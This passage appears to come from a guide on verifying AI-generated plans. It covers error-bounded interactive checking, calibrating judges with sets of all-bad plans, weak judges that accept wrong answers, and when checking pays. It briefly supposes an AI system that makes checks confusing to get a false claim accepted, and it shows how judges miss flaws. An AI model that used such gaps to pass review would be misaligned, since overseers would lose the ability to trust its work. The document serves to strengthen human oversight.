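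The main remedy is to keep the original reference. If the utility started with a plan that carried a 1% risk, accepted an extra 0.25 percentage points with each replacement and always made the latest plan the new reference, it would reach plan A's 4% after twelve replacements. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying margins partly to the existing drug's results against a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids a chain of comparisons by testing all the lengths of a treatment in one trial. Neither approach helps if the original reference was poor, and *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that comparing two unproven treatments usually teaches researchers little.

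### Acceptance by passed checks alone

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, proposes a check with a guaranteed limit on its error rate. A person questions an AI system about one fixed claim, for example that a plan meets every item on a list of requirements. Explanations may help the person decide what to ask, but only passed checks count towards acceptance.

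The person first needs two numbers for each check: q, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and c, the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. Together they limit how often a false claim can pass:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and the person divides it by q̄ after each passed check. They accept the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and reject it if a check fails or the time for checks runs out first. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the AI system answers.

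Suppose each test of a plan would expose an unacceptable one half the time, and the engineer does the test correctly at least 90% of the time. Then q̄ is 0.55, and six passed tests keep the chance of a false acceptance below 5%. With five plans, the utility could limit that chance to 1% for each, which takes eight tests per plan. But each test could also lead the engineer to reject a good plan by mistake. Even if the AI system answers every question adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good plan falls from 53% with six tests to 43% with eight.

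Weak checks quickly become impractical. Suppose a claim has 100 requirements, one of which is broken, and the person checks one at random each time. Each check has a 1% chance of landing on the broken requirement. With the same 90% reliability, the person would need more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% limit.

The guarantee assumes that the claim is definitely true or false, and that q and c hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the AI system tries to make the checks confusing, rather than just on average. The mathematics doesn't give values for q and c, and the paper has no experiments with people. If the list leaves out the utility's old valve, no number of random checks will find the fault. The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim, so a revised plan needs a new review, and each new review is another chance of a false acceptance.

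### Testing a procedure with sets of bad plans

A utility can measure its own error rates by giving judges sets of plans that it knows are all bad. These could be old plans that failed, or practice plans with planted faults like those used to train critics. The utility should also include sets with one good plan, without telling the judges how many good plans each set contains. It then counts how often judges accept a plan from an all-bad set and how often they reject a good plan, recording whether the good plan lost the comparison or failed the check.

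Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, ran such a test with simple arithmetic. They gave Jev 100 problems, each with three possible answers and a "none" option. Jev chose the correct answer 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "none" only 7% of the time when all three answers were wrong. This failure would not have shown up in a test that always included a correct answer.

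When Jev judged each candidate separately as true or false, it correctly rejected all three in 99% of the all-wrong sets, so it evidently could detect the errors, but not while choosing from a menu. Zhong and colleagues also kept the menu but rejected every answer whenever Jev gave "none" a probability of at least 3%, a threshold they had chosen on 20 other problems. Correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy when the correct answer was present fell only to 97%. However, a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, made no errors on the same arithmetic menus, and Jev had no trouble with questions about refund rules.

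A test of how accurately a judge accepts or rejects plans should use tasks as hard as the real ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations, run without the paper's acceptance rule, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model about its answers. Haiku accepted 15% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones on one set of science questions. On a harder set, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right.

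A small test can't prove that a procedure is safe. If judges reject every plan in 50 sets that contain only bad plans, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such sets with no mistakes. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the procedure look better than it is.

### When comparison alone is enough

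A check is worth making if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose 20% of winning travel itineraries are unsuitable, a check would catch 90% of those, and changing the bookings later costs £50. Checking saves £9 on average, so it isn't worth ten minutes of a well-paid person's time. If an unsuitable plan for pump software does £5 million of damage, checking at the same rates saves £900,000 on average.

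| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Compare only | Compare, then check the winner quickly |
| Serious harm | Compare, then try the winner on a small scale | Check, compare, then check the winner with new evidence |

Comparison is also enough when every option has already passed a check that still applies, as when an engineer chooses between two approved valve models. When an AI system makes small decisions repeatedly, the relevant harm is the total across all of them. If a system picks ten thousand itineraries a day and the same unnoticed flaw makes 20% of them unsuitable, the daily cost is £100,000, so a sample of the chosen itineraries is well worth checking.
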